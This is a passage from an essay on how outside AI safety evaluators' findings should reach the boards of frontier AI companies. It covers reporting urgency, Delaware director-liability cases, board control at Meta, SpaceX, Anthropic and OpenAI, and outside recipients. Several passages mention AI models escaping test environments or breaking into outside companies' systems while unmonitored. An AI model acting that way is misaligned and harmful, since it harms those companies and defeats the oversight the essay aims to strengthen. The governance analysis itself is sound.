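Setting agendas early adds to the delay. In an American study reported by Governance Intelligence, more than half of the organisations set theirs at least four weeks in advance. If a quarterly committee did the same and made no exceptions, it would not discuss a finding that arrived the day after the agenda closed until the meeting after next, about 17 weeks later. By then the company may have released the model and started to replace it.

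Some findings stay accurate longer than others. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly, because models and the methods of attacking them keep changing. Assurance about systems such as monitoring and access controls lasts longer, and assurance about governance lasts longest. A finding that nobody knows who can halt a release will probably still be true next quarter, but a test result about a particular model has to be reported before the decision to release it.

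Urgency is also different from severity. An evaluator might conclude that a company's safety framework overlooks an entire kind of risk. That is a critical finding, but directors would lose little by reading it on Friday instead of Tuesday. A finding needs a call the same day if serious harm could plausibly happen before the directors would otherwise learn of it. Examples might be:

- A model has got out of its test environment and staff have not contained it.
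- Monitoring is off for a model that is running now, and management has refused to switch it on or pause the model.
- The company will release a model this week on the strength of a test result that the evaluator knows to be wrong.
- Someone is deleting records that the evaluator needs to establish what happened.

If the monitor was already working again when the evaluator discovered the three-week gap, and the records showed no sign of trouble, a letter within a few days would be enough. If the evaluator discovered the gap on the ninth day, with the monitor still off, it should first call the engineers, who can fix the fault in minutes. It should then call the committee's chair the same day, even if the engineers have fixed the fault, because the directors may want to know what else was running unmonitored.

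A phone call can't replace a meeting because, as Shapira and colleagues note, boards don't make decisions in informal calls or take minutes of them. The committee therefore needs a rule that lets its chair call a formal meeting within a day or two, and the authority to postpone a release until then. Without that authority, the company could release the model while the directors were still scheduling the meeting.

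Evaluators could also call too often. After several false alarms, a chair may stop treating the calls as urgent. The evaluator should follow each call with a short note explaining why the finding could not wait, and the committee could review these notes once a year. Some false alarms are worth tolerating, since an unnecessary call takes half an hour of a director's time, while a missed call could let a dangerous release go ahead. The evaluator's contract should list the phone numbers of at least two independent directors in case the chair can't be reached.

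## Whether knowing about a risk exposes directors to lawsuits

Directors who receive an evaluator's warning become easier to sue mainly if they ignore it. Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's courts seldom let shareholders sue directors who tried to deal with a danger, even if they failed. But they have let shareholders sue directors who had no proper way of learning about one. A lawyer who tells a board to avoid evaluators' findings therefore reduces the directors' risk of being sued for ignoring a warning, but increases their risk of being sued for having no proper way to learn about dangers.

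### How directors can breach the duty of oversight

The duty of oversight dates from a 1996 decision about Caremark International, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million in fines and repayments over its dealings with doctors who received money from it and referred patients. Shareholders said the directors should have noticed. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they have a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Lawyers still call suits alleging a failure of oversight Caremark claims.

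In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*, a law firm's note on the ruling, sets out the two possible claims:

- In a no-system claim, shareholders say the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system.
- In a red-flag claim, they say the directors had a system but "consciously failed" to monitor it, usually by ignoring a warning, or red flag, that had reached them.

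The directors won that case. Their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. Regulators had made the bank hire KPMG to review its compliance programme. The court used KPMG's report as evidence that the board had a reporting system, so an outside evaluator helped to protect the directors. Morris James' *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), another firm's note, says the ruling should comfort directors who worried about wrongdoing they didn't know about.

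Thirteen years later, the same court made it legally riskier for directors to be uninformed. Blue Bell, an ice cream company, had a listeria outbreak in 2015. Three people died (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). According to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the company had to recall all its products, stop production at every plant and lay off more than a third of its workforce. A lower court had dismissed the shareholders' suit, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it.

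Blue Bell's managers had given the board some favourable information about food safety, but nothing in the minutes suggested that they had told it about the worrying test results they had seen. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors pointed out that government inspectors visited the plants and that the company sometimes commissioned audits. The court was not persuaded, because the inspection and audit results had gone to management and did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety. The case later settled for $60 million.

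An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If it hires excellent evaluators but leaves all their reports with management, a court might hardly count their work as oversight by the board.

Boeing's directors faced both claims after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Zurn (2021), the judge in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, found that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had ignored the red flag raised by the first crash. The shareholders had obtained more than 630,000 pages of company records before suing, so Zurn inferred that any evidence helpful to the directors would have been in those records if it existed. A board that discusses a safety finding carefully but keeps no record may therefore get no credit for the discussion.

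The directors settled for $237.5 million, one of the largest sums ever in a suit of this kind, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). Boeing also created a safety committee of independent directors and promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

### Why most of these suits fail

Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Will (2026), a Delaware judge, describes the duty of care as a matter of process, meaning that directors have to engage with the issues and ask hard questions but don't have to succeed. Delaware also lets companies adopt a charter clause that excuses directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, even if they were grossly negligent. Most large companies have one. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders who want damages have to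 show that directors knew they were neglecting their duties.

Shareholders also have to get past the board before they reach a trial. They are suing on the company's behalf, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. To take over that decision, they have to set out specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. They have to do this without the power to question witnesses or demand most internal emails.

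The case of SolarWinds, a software company, shows how hard this is. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its software updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers. The company's shares lost almost 40% of their value. In the 26 months between its stock market listing and the discovery of the attack, the full board never discussed cybersecurity, and one committee had a single briefing on it.

The company had also used the password "solarwinds123" for at least two years. An outsider emailed the company's IT team about it in November 2019, but nothing suggested that anyone had told the directors. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the directors could not have acted in bad faith over a problem they did not know about.

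The lawyers' objection therefore has merit. An outsider had found a serious weakness, but the finding never reached the board, which helped the directors. The claim that the board had no reporting system also failed, because two committees were responsible for cybersecurity and one had discussed it. The judge called the committees' work "far from ideal" in hindsight, but the claim required an utter failure to have a reporting system, not just a poor one.

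Directors of AI companies should be careful about relying on this case. The Delaware Court of Chancery emphasised that SolarWinds had not broken any law. It was the victim of a crime. Crime is a business risk, and courts usually let directors decide how much to spend on preventing it. No Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk.

Many failures at a frontier company would be harder to describe as business risks. A company that goes three weeks without the monitoring its safety framework promises, for example, may violate California's SB 53. A framework that is too weak looks more like a business risk, at least where no law sets the standard. So a review of whether the company follows its framework probably exposes directors to more legal risk than a review of whether the framework is adequate, even if the second review finds a greater danger.

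The source of the harm could also matter. If criminals misused a model, the directors could compare the company to SolarWinds. That comparison would be much weaker if the company's own model had broken out of a test that staff were supposed to be watching.

### When a warning becomes a red flag

In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing airliner at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, but this time Boeing's directors had discussed safety at every board meeting, and their new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders drew on the directors' own papers to list 95 pages of alleged red flags.

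Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* in August 2026. The judge warned that treating almost every report as a red flag could turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Some reports described problems that management had failed to solve. For example, workers wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete about as often in 2023 as in 2021. But management had been investigating the causes and retraining staff, and the law presumes that directors respond to such reports in good faith.

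Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the ruling as setting four conditions for a red flag:

- The directors actually saw the warning.
- It showed such a clear need to act that ignoring it would imply a conscious disregard of their duty.
- It pointed to misconduct similar to what later harmed the company.
- It concerned more than a routine business risk.

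A direct letter from an evaluator would meet the first condition and could easily meet the second. A management summary often wouldn't. Boeing's directors had read that the aviation regulator had sent the company letters of investigation and notices of formal action. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the letters and notices were about, so they did not count as red flags. A summary that mentions eleven recommendations, "some of them on monitoring", could protect an AI company's directors in the same way. Directors therefore have some legal reason to prefer vague papers.

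The ruling also makes it safer for directors to receive detailed reports, as long as they act on them. After the door plug incident, Boeing's safety committee met within a day and twice more the following week, and some of its members planned to join an inspection of the factory. Directors who respond to an evaluator's report in a similar way are unlikely to face a successful claim, even if the repair doesn't fully work.

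Slow responses are riskier. Yim and colleagues contrast the Boeing case with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank, in which another Delaware judge let a suit proceed. The bank's board had responded to warnings about illegal practices but took a year and a half to end them, apparently so that the bank could find a way to replace the lost revenue. The judge also accepted that several weaker warnings could together amount to a red flag. An AI company that put off repairing its monitoring until after a profitable release could look rather similar.

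All these rulings came at an early stage, when the court assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true. They show which suits may continue, not what a judge would have decided after hearing the directors' evidence.

### The same finding under two arrangements

Suppose an evaluator reports that nobody monitored a model for three weeks, that this broke a promise in the company's safety framework, and that the same fault could recur. Two months later, the fault switches off monitoring again, and an unmonitored model breaks into a customer's systems. The company loses $1 billion, and shareholders sue the directors.

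The table compares Arrangement 1, in which management summarises the finding, with Arrangement 4, in which directors get the full report and meet the evaluator privately.

| | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 4, and the board acts | Arrangement 4, and the board does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the directors knew | The evaluator made eleven recommendations, some on monitoring | The company had broken its promise, and it could happen again | The company had broken its promise, and it could happen again |
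| What the minutes show | The board "noted" management's summary | A private session, a deadline for the repair and a plan to test it | A private session and no decision |
| What a shareholder could plead | The board had no real system for hearing about safety failures | The repair was too slow or too weak | The directors knew that the company was breaking its framework, and probably the law, and let it continue |
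| What defence remains | A system existed, and nothing in the summary revealed a breach | The directors responded in good faith | They had a good reason to wait, such as credible evidence that the fault was gone |
| Likely result | Dismissal, if the board regularly discussed safety | Dismissal | A serious chance that the suit goes ahead |

Arrangement 4 makes the no-system claim very hard to bring, because directors' questioning of an outside evaluator is among the strongest evidence that a reporting system exists. It also provides the best evidence for a red-flag claim, though that evidence is dangerous only to directors who can't explain what they did after learning of the risk.

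The directors don't have to accept the evaluator's advice. They could decide that the fault was harmless, or that a different repair would work better, and the courts would presume they had decided in good faith. But they should record their reason. A sentence such as "The committee postponed the repair for two weeks because engineers were watching the model by hand" would help them much more than "The committee noted the report".

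A director who wants the board to act may be outvoted. Courts consider each director separately, so this director should have the objection recorded in the minutes. Having read the evaluator's report would help the director make that objection specific.

Arrangement 1 looks almost as safe for directors as acting on a full report, but only if they did not choose it in order to stay ignorant. *Stone v. Ritter* bars directors from "disabling themselves from being informed". If a director emailed the chief executive, "Keep the evaluator's report away from us, so nobody can say we knew," that email would be strong evidence of bad faith. The directors of SolarWinds benefited because others failed to inform them, and nobody showed that the directors had arranged that failure.

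Arrangement 1 creates more legal risk for executives than for directors. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery ruled that executives also owe a duty of oversight, which can include reporting red flags upwards. A Delaware company's charter can't protect executives from damages when shareholders sue on the company's behalf over an executive's carelessness. Executives who send the board the evaluator's full report therefore avoid one possible accusation, that they failed to pass on the red flags in it.

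### Relying on an expert

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law gives directors another defence. It fully protects those who rely in good faith on information from the company's executives, employees and board committees. It also protects them when they rely on an outside expert, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence.

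Judges do apply this protection. In a merger dispute, for instance, a Delaware court ruled for the directors of a company called DAVA without a trial, partly because the directors had reasonably relied on advice in good faith.

Under the statute, the expert can be chosen "by or on behalf of the corporation", so an evaluator hired by management rather than the board probably qualifies. The statute doesn't require payment, so an unpaid evaluator such as METR could also qualify if the company selected it carefully. It is less clear whether a government body such as Britain's AISI qualifies, because a company that agrees to let AISI test a model has hardly selected it from several candidates. Directors who want firmer protection could ask their own adviser to review AISI's findings and then rely on the adviser.

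In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a Disney executive's severance pay, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for shareholders to overcome this defence. Three of them matter most here:

- The directors did not actually rely on the expert.
- They did not rely on the expert in good faith.
- The company did not choose the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were to blame for that.

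Directors could not rely in good faith on a clean report about one part of one model's training as proof that the whole company was safe, particularly if the evaluator had told them how little it had seen. A private session with the evaluator could therefore make a clean report less useful in defending a lawsuit, but it would also give directors a more accurate idea of what they could rely on.

Directors who reject the evaluator's advice get no protection from its report under section 141(e), because they aren't relying on it. They could rely on someone else, such as a second evaluator or the company's engineers. But if the evaluator finds that the head of safety broke a promise, the head of safety's assurance that nothing went wrong is a poor basis for good-faith reliance. A second outside opinion would be much better, even if it took only a few days.

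Section 141(e) should ease directors' fears about direct reporting, but it doesn't give them a reason to prefer it, because it also protects them when they rely on management's summary. They lose that protection, however, if they have good cause to distrust the summary.

### What shareholders can obtain

Delaware lets shareholders inspect company records before they sue if they show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. After Boeing's 2021 court defeat, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stressed that boards should document their oversight in records they could give these shareholders.

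In March 2025 Delaware limited this right mainly to formal records, including board and committee minutes and the materials directors received in connection with their decisions. Shareholders can get other records, such as executives' emails, only in limited circumstances. They might have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. Boeing's shareholders would probably get far fewer than 630,000 pages today.

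Even with the 2025 limits, shareholders could still obtain the evaluator's report under Arrangement 4, because it would usually be among the materials for a committee's decision. Under Arrangement 1, the full report stays with management, and shareholders may never see it. The limits have therefore given directors who want to protect themselves a stronger reason to prefer a summary.

The new wording could also reward boards that decide nothing. If the directors merely noted a report, the company could refuse to hand it over, arguing that they did not receive it in connection with any decision. A judge might not accept this argument, and to make it the company would have to say that its board had done nothing about a safety warning.

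If the company's lawyers commissioned the evaluation to give legal advice, the company may be able to withhold the report as privileged, though the privilege would not cover the underlying facts. Directors would still have read the report, so they would need to act on it just as they would if it were not privileged.

### Who pays

Directors seldom pay these settlements themselves. According to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021), insurers paid the whole sum in the Boeing case. The legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006) searched for cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid out of their own pockets. They found 13, including Enron and WorldCom.

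Insurance matters because a Delaware company generally can't reimburse directors for damages they owe to the company itself. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but the exclusion often applies only after a final court ruling establishes the wrongdoing. Directors therefore have a strong reason to settle before a judgment.

Shareholders sued Meta's directors and some executives, accusing the directors of failing to make Facebook comply with its 2012 privacy order. They wanted the defendants to repay the company about $8 billion for fines and other costs. The trial began on 16 July 2025, and the two sides announced a settlement the next day. The amount, which became public that November, was $190 million, or about 2% of what the shareholders had sought.

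The defendants had argued in court papers that Facebook hired an outside firm to check its compliance, but the case settled before the court ruled on that argument. A ruling would have helped show how far a favourable outside report protects a board, particularly as PwC had found the company's privacy controls effective during the Cambridge Analytica affair.

Knowing about a problem can also affect the insurance. An insurer that sells a new policy, or raises the limit on an old one, often asks whether anyone covered knows of facts that could lead to a claim. Directors who have just read about three unmonitored weeks may have to disclose this, and the insurer could charge more or exclude the incident. This is a cost of direct reporting, but it falls mostly on the company, which usually pays the premiums.

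### Public statements about safety

Federal law also lets investors sue companies and directors who knowingly or recklessly make false or misleading statements to them. If the evaluator tells the board that monitoring failed and the company then announces that it monitors every test, investors could use the evaluator's report as evidence that the board knew the announcement was false.

A federal court refused to dismiss an investors' suit over Boeing's public statements about safety, although the Delaware suit over the door plug later failed. Zurn explained that the federal case was about what Boeing had said about its oversight, whereas the Delaware case was about the oversight itself. In August 2026, a federal appeals court reversed the decision that had let the investors in the federal case sue as a class, because they had no sound method of calculating everyone's losses, according to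 Yim and colleagues.

SB 53 adds a risk for the company because it forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they have followed their safety frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Once the directors have the evaluator's report, the company will find it harder to claim that a false statement was an honest mistake.

The easiest way to avoid this problem is to correct the statement, which directors can do only if they know it is wrong. Direct reports from evaluators could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, but they also give directors a chance to prevent it.

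When a company first sells its shares to the public, ignorance becomes a much worse defence. Directors are liable for important false statements in the registration document unless they can show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statements were true. (The company itself doesn't have that defence.) A director who had avoided an evaluator's report would struggle to show that they had investigated reasonably.

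### Companies outside Delaware

SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Under a Texas law from May 2025, courts presume that directors of listed companies, and of other companies that choose to be covered, acted in good faith. To overcome that presumption, a shareholder must prove something like fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. An evaluator's report could still help prove that directors knew the company was breaking the law.

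But few shareholders may be able to bring such a case. The law lets many companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be $30 billion. Directors protected by such a rule would have little reason to refuse an evaluator's findings for fear of being sued by shareholders.

Nevada also makes directors harder to sue. Morris James (2026) describes a case in which shareholders objected to a company's move there from Delaware because it could reduce the liability of its directors and controlling shareholder. The Delaware Supreme Court held that, on the facts alleged, this possible reduction in liability was not the kind of special benefit that would justify closer scrutiny by the courts. A company worried about liability can therefore consider moving. That seems more honest than keeping its directors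 uninformed, though it is not necessarily something its shareholders should welcome.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is unusual because it belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which has no shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are more likely to question how the committee handles a warning. Members who also sit on the for-profit company's board owe separate duties there, and that company's shareholders could sue them over those duties.

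### Who benefits if directors don't know

Directors have a fairly small personal interest in not knowing about a risk. Insurance and the company's charter protect them from most of the financial loss, but a lawsuit can still take years, damage their reputations and put their private emails in the newspapers. Some good candidates may refuse to join a board that receives alarming reports. The company can address these concerns without hiding the findings from directors, by buying enough insurance and giving them their own lawyer.

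The company's interest is usually the opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitoring fault creates a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the company $10 billion and the public another $40 billion. A $100 million repair would reduce the chance to 1%.

| | Calculation | Expected benefit of the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company | 4% × $10 billion, minus $100 million | $300 million |
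| The public | 4% × $40 billion | $1.6 billion |

If the directors never learn of the fault and management leaves it alone, the company and the public lose an expected total of $1.9 billion. In return, a few directors are slightly less likely to face a lawsuit that insurers would probably pay for. Even large errors in these numbers would not change the comparison much.

The public's interest also differs from the company's. If the repair cost $600 million, the company would expect to lose $200 million by making it, but the public would still gain $1.6 billion. Directors could then decide in good faith to accept the risk. A Delaware court would probably treat that as a business decision, as long as the company was obeying the law.

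Oversight lawsuits do little to correct that, because they compensate the company rather than the people it has harmed. Boeing received the $237.5 million from its directors' insurers, and the families of those killed in the crashes had to seek compensation separately.

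## When the board is not independent or does not act

Direct reporting helps only if directors can overrule management and are willing to do so. At Meta and SpaceX, two of the six companies that signed the White House accord, the chief executive has enough votes to replace the directors. The other four boards have more freedom, but they may be unable to use their legal power in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days. A finding can therefore reach the board intact and still change nothing. A company can reduce this risk by letting evaluators also report to someone outside the board, and by making it awkward for directors to leave a finding unanswered.

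### Who can remove the directors

The companies have promised committees of independent directors. But a director with no other tie to the company may still owe the seat to whoever controls the votes. Delaware's courts have long accepted that such directors can be independent, and many probably are, but these directors also know that whoever controls the votes decides whether they stay.

| Company | Who can remove most of the directors | Is this the chief executive? |
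| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Yes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, with most of the votes | Yes |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly more than half of the votes between them | No, but both are directors |
| Nvidia | Ordinary shareholders, with one vote per share | No. Jensen Huang owns less than 4% of the company |
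| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, whose board chooses its own members | No, but Sam Altman was on both boards in late 2025 |
| Anthropic, after its planned share sale | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No |

An evaluator's report could still do some good at Meta or SpaceX. Directors can persuade a chief executive they can't overrule, and they can resign and explain why. But if Zuckerberg or Musk has read the finding and decided to release the model anyway, a committee can keep objecting only as long as he tolerates it.

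Outside pressure can make members of a board committee harder to remove. Under the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook, only a supermajority can remove a member of the company's privacy committee. Meta could give members of its new AI committee the same protection.

Google DeepMind differs because its executives don't control its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's directors could overrule them as long as Page and Brin, who control the shareholder vote, didn't object. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. That may have been fortunate for direct reporting, since a board at some distance from the laboratory has less reason to defend it. But Alphabet's directors also have many other businesses to think about.

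The OpenAI Foundation can replace the directors of the for-profit company, but the two boards overlap so much that the Foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. The arrangement might also change. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

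### Anthropic's trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement for controlling its board. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale, describes how two bodies divide control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

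The public can buy a third kind of share but will never have more than 49.9% of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share follows the public's votes if most of the founders can't agree on how to use it. The founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, but the trust's share has no such expiry.

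On paper, Anthropic's directors could overrule the chief executive, Dario Amodei, without losing their seats, because a majority of them answer to trustees he does not appoint.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust could elect four of the board's seven directors in early October 2026, but one of those four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' directors included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. The chief executive could break a tie, so if the board had split along those lines over whether to delay a model, he would have settled the matter, even though the evaluator had criticised his decision. Filling the vacant seat would give the trust's directors a majority.

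Daniela Amodei also chairs Anthropic's board and is the chief executive's sister, so two executives could decide how much time a safety finding gets. An external evaluator at Anthropic would benefit a good deal from a private session with the trust's directors.

The trust also has limits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they act mainly through the directors they choose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so it is hard for an evaluator to know how secure the trustees' position is.

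### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's directors sat on the board of a non-profit that controlled the business. They chose their own successors, and no shareholder could remove them. But this formal independence was not enough to let them act freely.

On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman. They had at least some evidence. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The directors shared very little of their evidence with the public or most of the staff.

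By Monday, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

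Many employees stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Some also admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. The directors' legal right to dismiss a chief executive didn't help them once the staff and the main investor could move the company's work elsewhere.

The board mainly lacked power that weekend. It had already acted on its conclusion, so another report from an evaluator would not have given it more votes or stopped Microsoft from hiring people. But the board's stated reason, "not consistently candid," gave people very little to weigh against a chief executive they knew. Directors might have kept more employees on their side if they could have shown them an outside evaluator's finding that the company had broken a specific safety promise.

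The case also suggests that a board needs a less drastic power than dismissal. Few engineers would resign because a committee delayed a release for two weeks to have the monitoring repaired. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now order such a delay. I expect directors would use this power more readily than dismissal and be less likely to lose their seats for it, although a long delay to an important model could still bring the same people into conflict.

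Anthropic has not faced this test. Its trust could appoint directors who then dismiss the chief executive, but the founders and much of the staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

### Telling someone outside the boardroom

If the directors can't or won't act, an evaluator needs another recipient. Each of the candidates has a different weakness.

A regulator may be able to punish the company, as the FTC punished Facebook, but the United States has no federal agency with general power over the safety of AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the administration's AI task force has told companies to report incidents to it. That covers models that have already misbehaved, but an evaluator would often want to report a weakness before anything happens.

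Reporting to the government also carries political risk. The federal centre that tests AI models is part of the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. The government's framework for vetting models before release is voluntary, and in August Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. An evaluator who told officials about three unmonitored weeks would have little idea how they would respond. They might overlook the lapse or make an example of the company, depending on whether they liked it.

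At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a good second recipient of evaluators' reports, particularly for a complaint about the board itself. Its trustees can keep trade secrets, have no shares to protect and can replace directors who ignore a warning. Under the trust's original terms, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they also receive advance notice of certain important board decisions.

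But replacing directors is slow, and it is an odd response to a broken monitor. The four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well placed to judge whether directors are doing their job, but they would need help to judge a disputed estimate. Mowshowitz also doubts that the trust is really an AI safety body. Most of the other signatories have nothing comparable, and the OpenAI Foundation overlaps too much with the company's own board to count.

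Publicity works even where one person controls the votes, because customers, employees and legislators don't depend on Zuckerberg or Musk for their positions. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes a gap that publicity also covers. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. The public learned of these failures because the companies chose to disclose them.

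Publication alone often has little effect that outsiders can see. The Belfer Center found no adequate documented response to most of the significant public findings it studied. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues found large differences in how companies scored on the public commitments they made in 2023, with OpenAI highest at 83%. A full public report could also show attackers where a company is weak. An evaluator could avoid most of that risk by announcing only that a serious finding remains unanswered.

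Reporting to everyone at once is the hardest option for management to control, but it can blur responsibility, because the directors and the regulator may each wait for the other to act. A mistaken finding would also spread before anyone had corrected it. Except in emergencies, it seems better to give the board a short time to respond before telling anyone outside the company.

### Two plans from November 2026

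A paper published in November 2026 sets out a fairly complete system for sending findings to several recipients. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems against agreed requirements. They give each audience a different amount of detail:

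| Recipient | What it would receive |
| --- | --- |
| The company and the body that licenses evaluators | The full report and record, including confidential material |
| A regulator or court | The full report and record, if the company needs to take corrective action |
| A panel settling a dispute | The parts that concern the dispute |
| Standard-setters and policymakers | Anonymous findings combined from many evaluations |
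| The public | A short statement of the scope, the result and its limits |

Under this system, the company can't hide a bad report from the licensing body, which has a copy from the start. The company must also document what it did about each finding and why. The evaluator then tests the fix and checks that it hasn't broken something else. If the company and the evaluator still disagree, a panel of other evaluators reviews the dispute, and anything unresolved stays on the record.

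The plan doesn't specify who at "the company" receives the full report, so it could be the board or the executive responsible for the fault. Adding "and the committee of its board that oversees safety" would change this part of the plan from something like Arrangement 2 to Arrangement 3.

The larger difficulty is that most of the system doesn't exist, including the licensing body, the panels and an arbitrator with binding powers. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge this. Several of them work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they may be optimistic about the demand for it.

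Legislators have created a few parts of a system of external oversight. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations seek official designation as evaluators, but it doesn't require developers to use one. Illinois went further in July with a law that, from 2028, will require large frontier developers to undergo independent annual audits of their assessments of catastrophic risk. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by evaluators that the Commerce Department licenses. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI supports the bill.

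Dario Amodei's plan relies more on the government. In September, Amodei called for outside teams with employee-like access to check whether companies kept their safety commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would put evaluators inside frontier companies, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

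Officials' power to block training matters most here because it doesn't depend on the board. If an evaluator at Meta or SpaceX found something terrible and the chief executive wanted to continue, officials could stop the work.

They would probably use that power only in extreme cases. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Three weeks without monitoring would not meet that test unless the evaluator could show what the unmonitored model was about to do.

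A high threshold leaves serious findings that fall below it with the board, though it has some merit, since few people would want officials to halt a company's research over every broken promise. Kalkar and colleagues also object that companies are shaping the rules for their own evaluation. A plan from the head of one frontier company deserves suspicion for that reason, even if it would bind that company too.

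### Making it costly to do nothing

Evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht. Bogen's examples include compulsory repairs and a way to tell people outside the company about failed checks. A company could put much of this into the evaluator's contract without waiting for a law. For the three unmonitored weeks, the timetable might run as follows:

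1. On day 1, the evaluator sends the finding to the board committee and to management.
2. By day 14, the committee replies in writing. It says what the company will repair and by when, or why the committee accepts the risk.
3. By day 45, the evaluator switches the monitor off in a test to see whether anyone notices.
4. If the committee hasn't replied or the repair has failed, the evaluator writes to the full board, which has another week.
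5. After that, the evaluator may tell a named outsider, such as Anthropic's trust, a state attorney general or a future licensing body.

These dates are only an illustration, and an urgent finding would need a much shorter timetable. Financial auditors can report to the SEC within days of warning a board about certain illegal acts.

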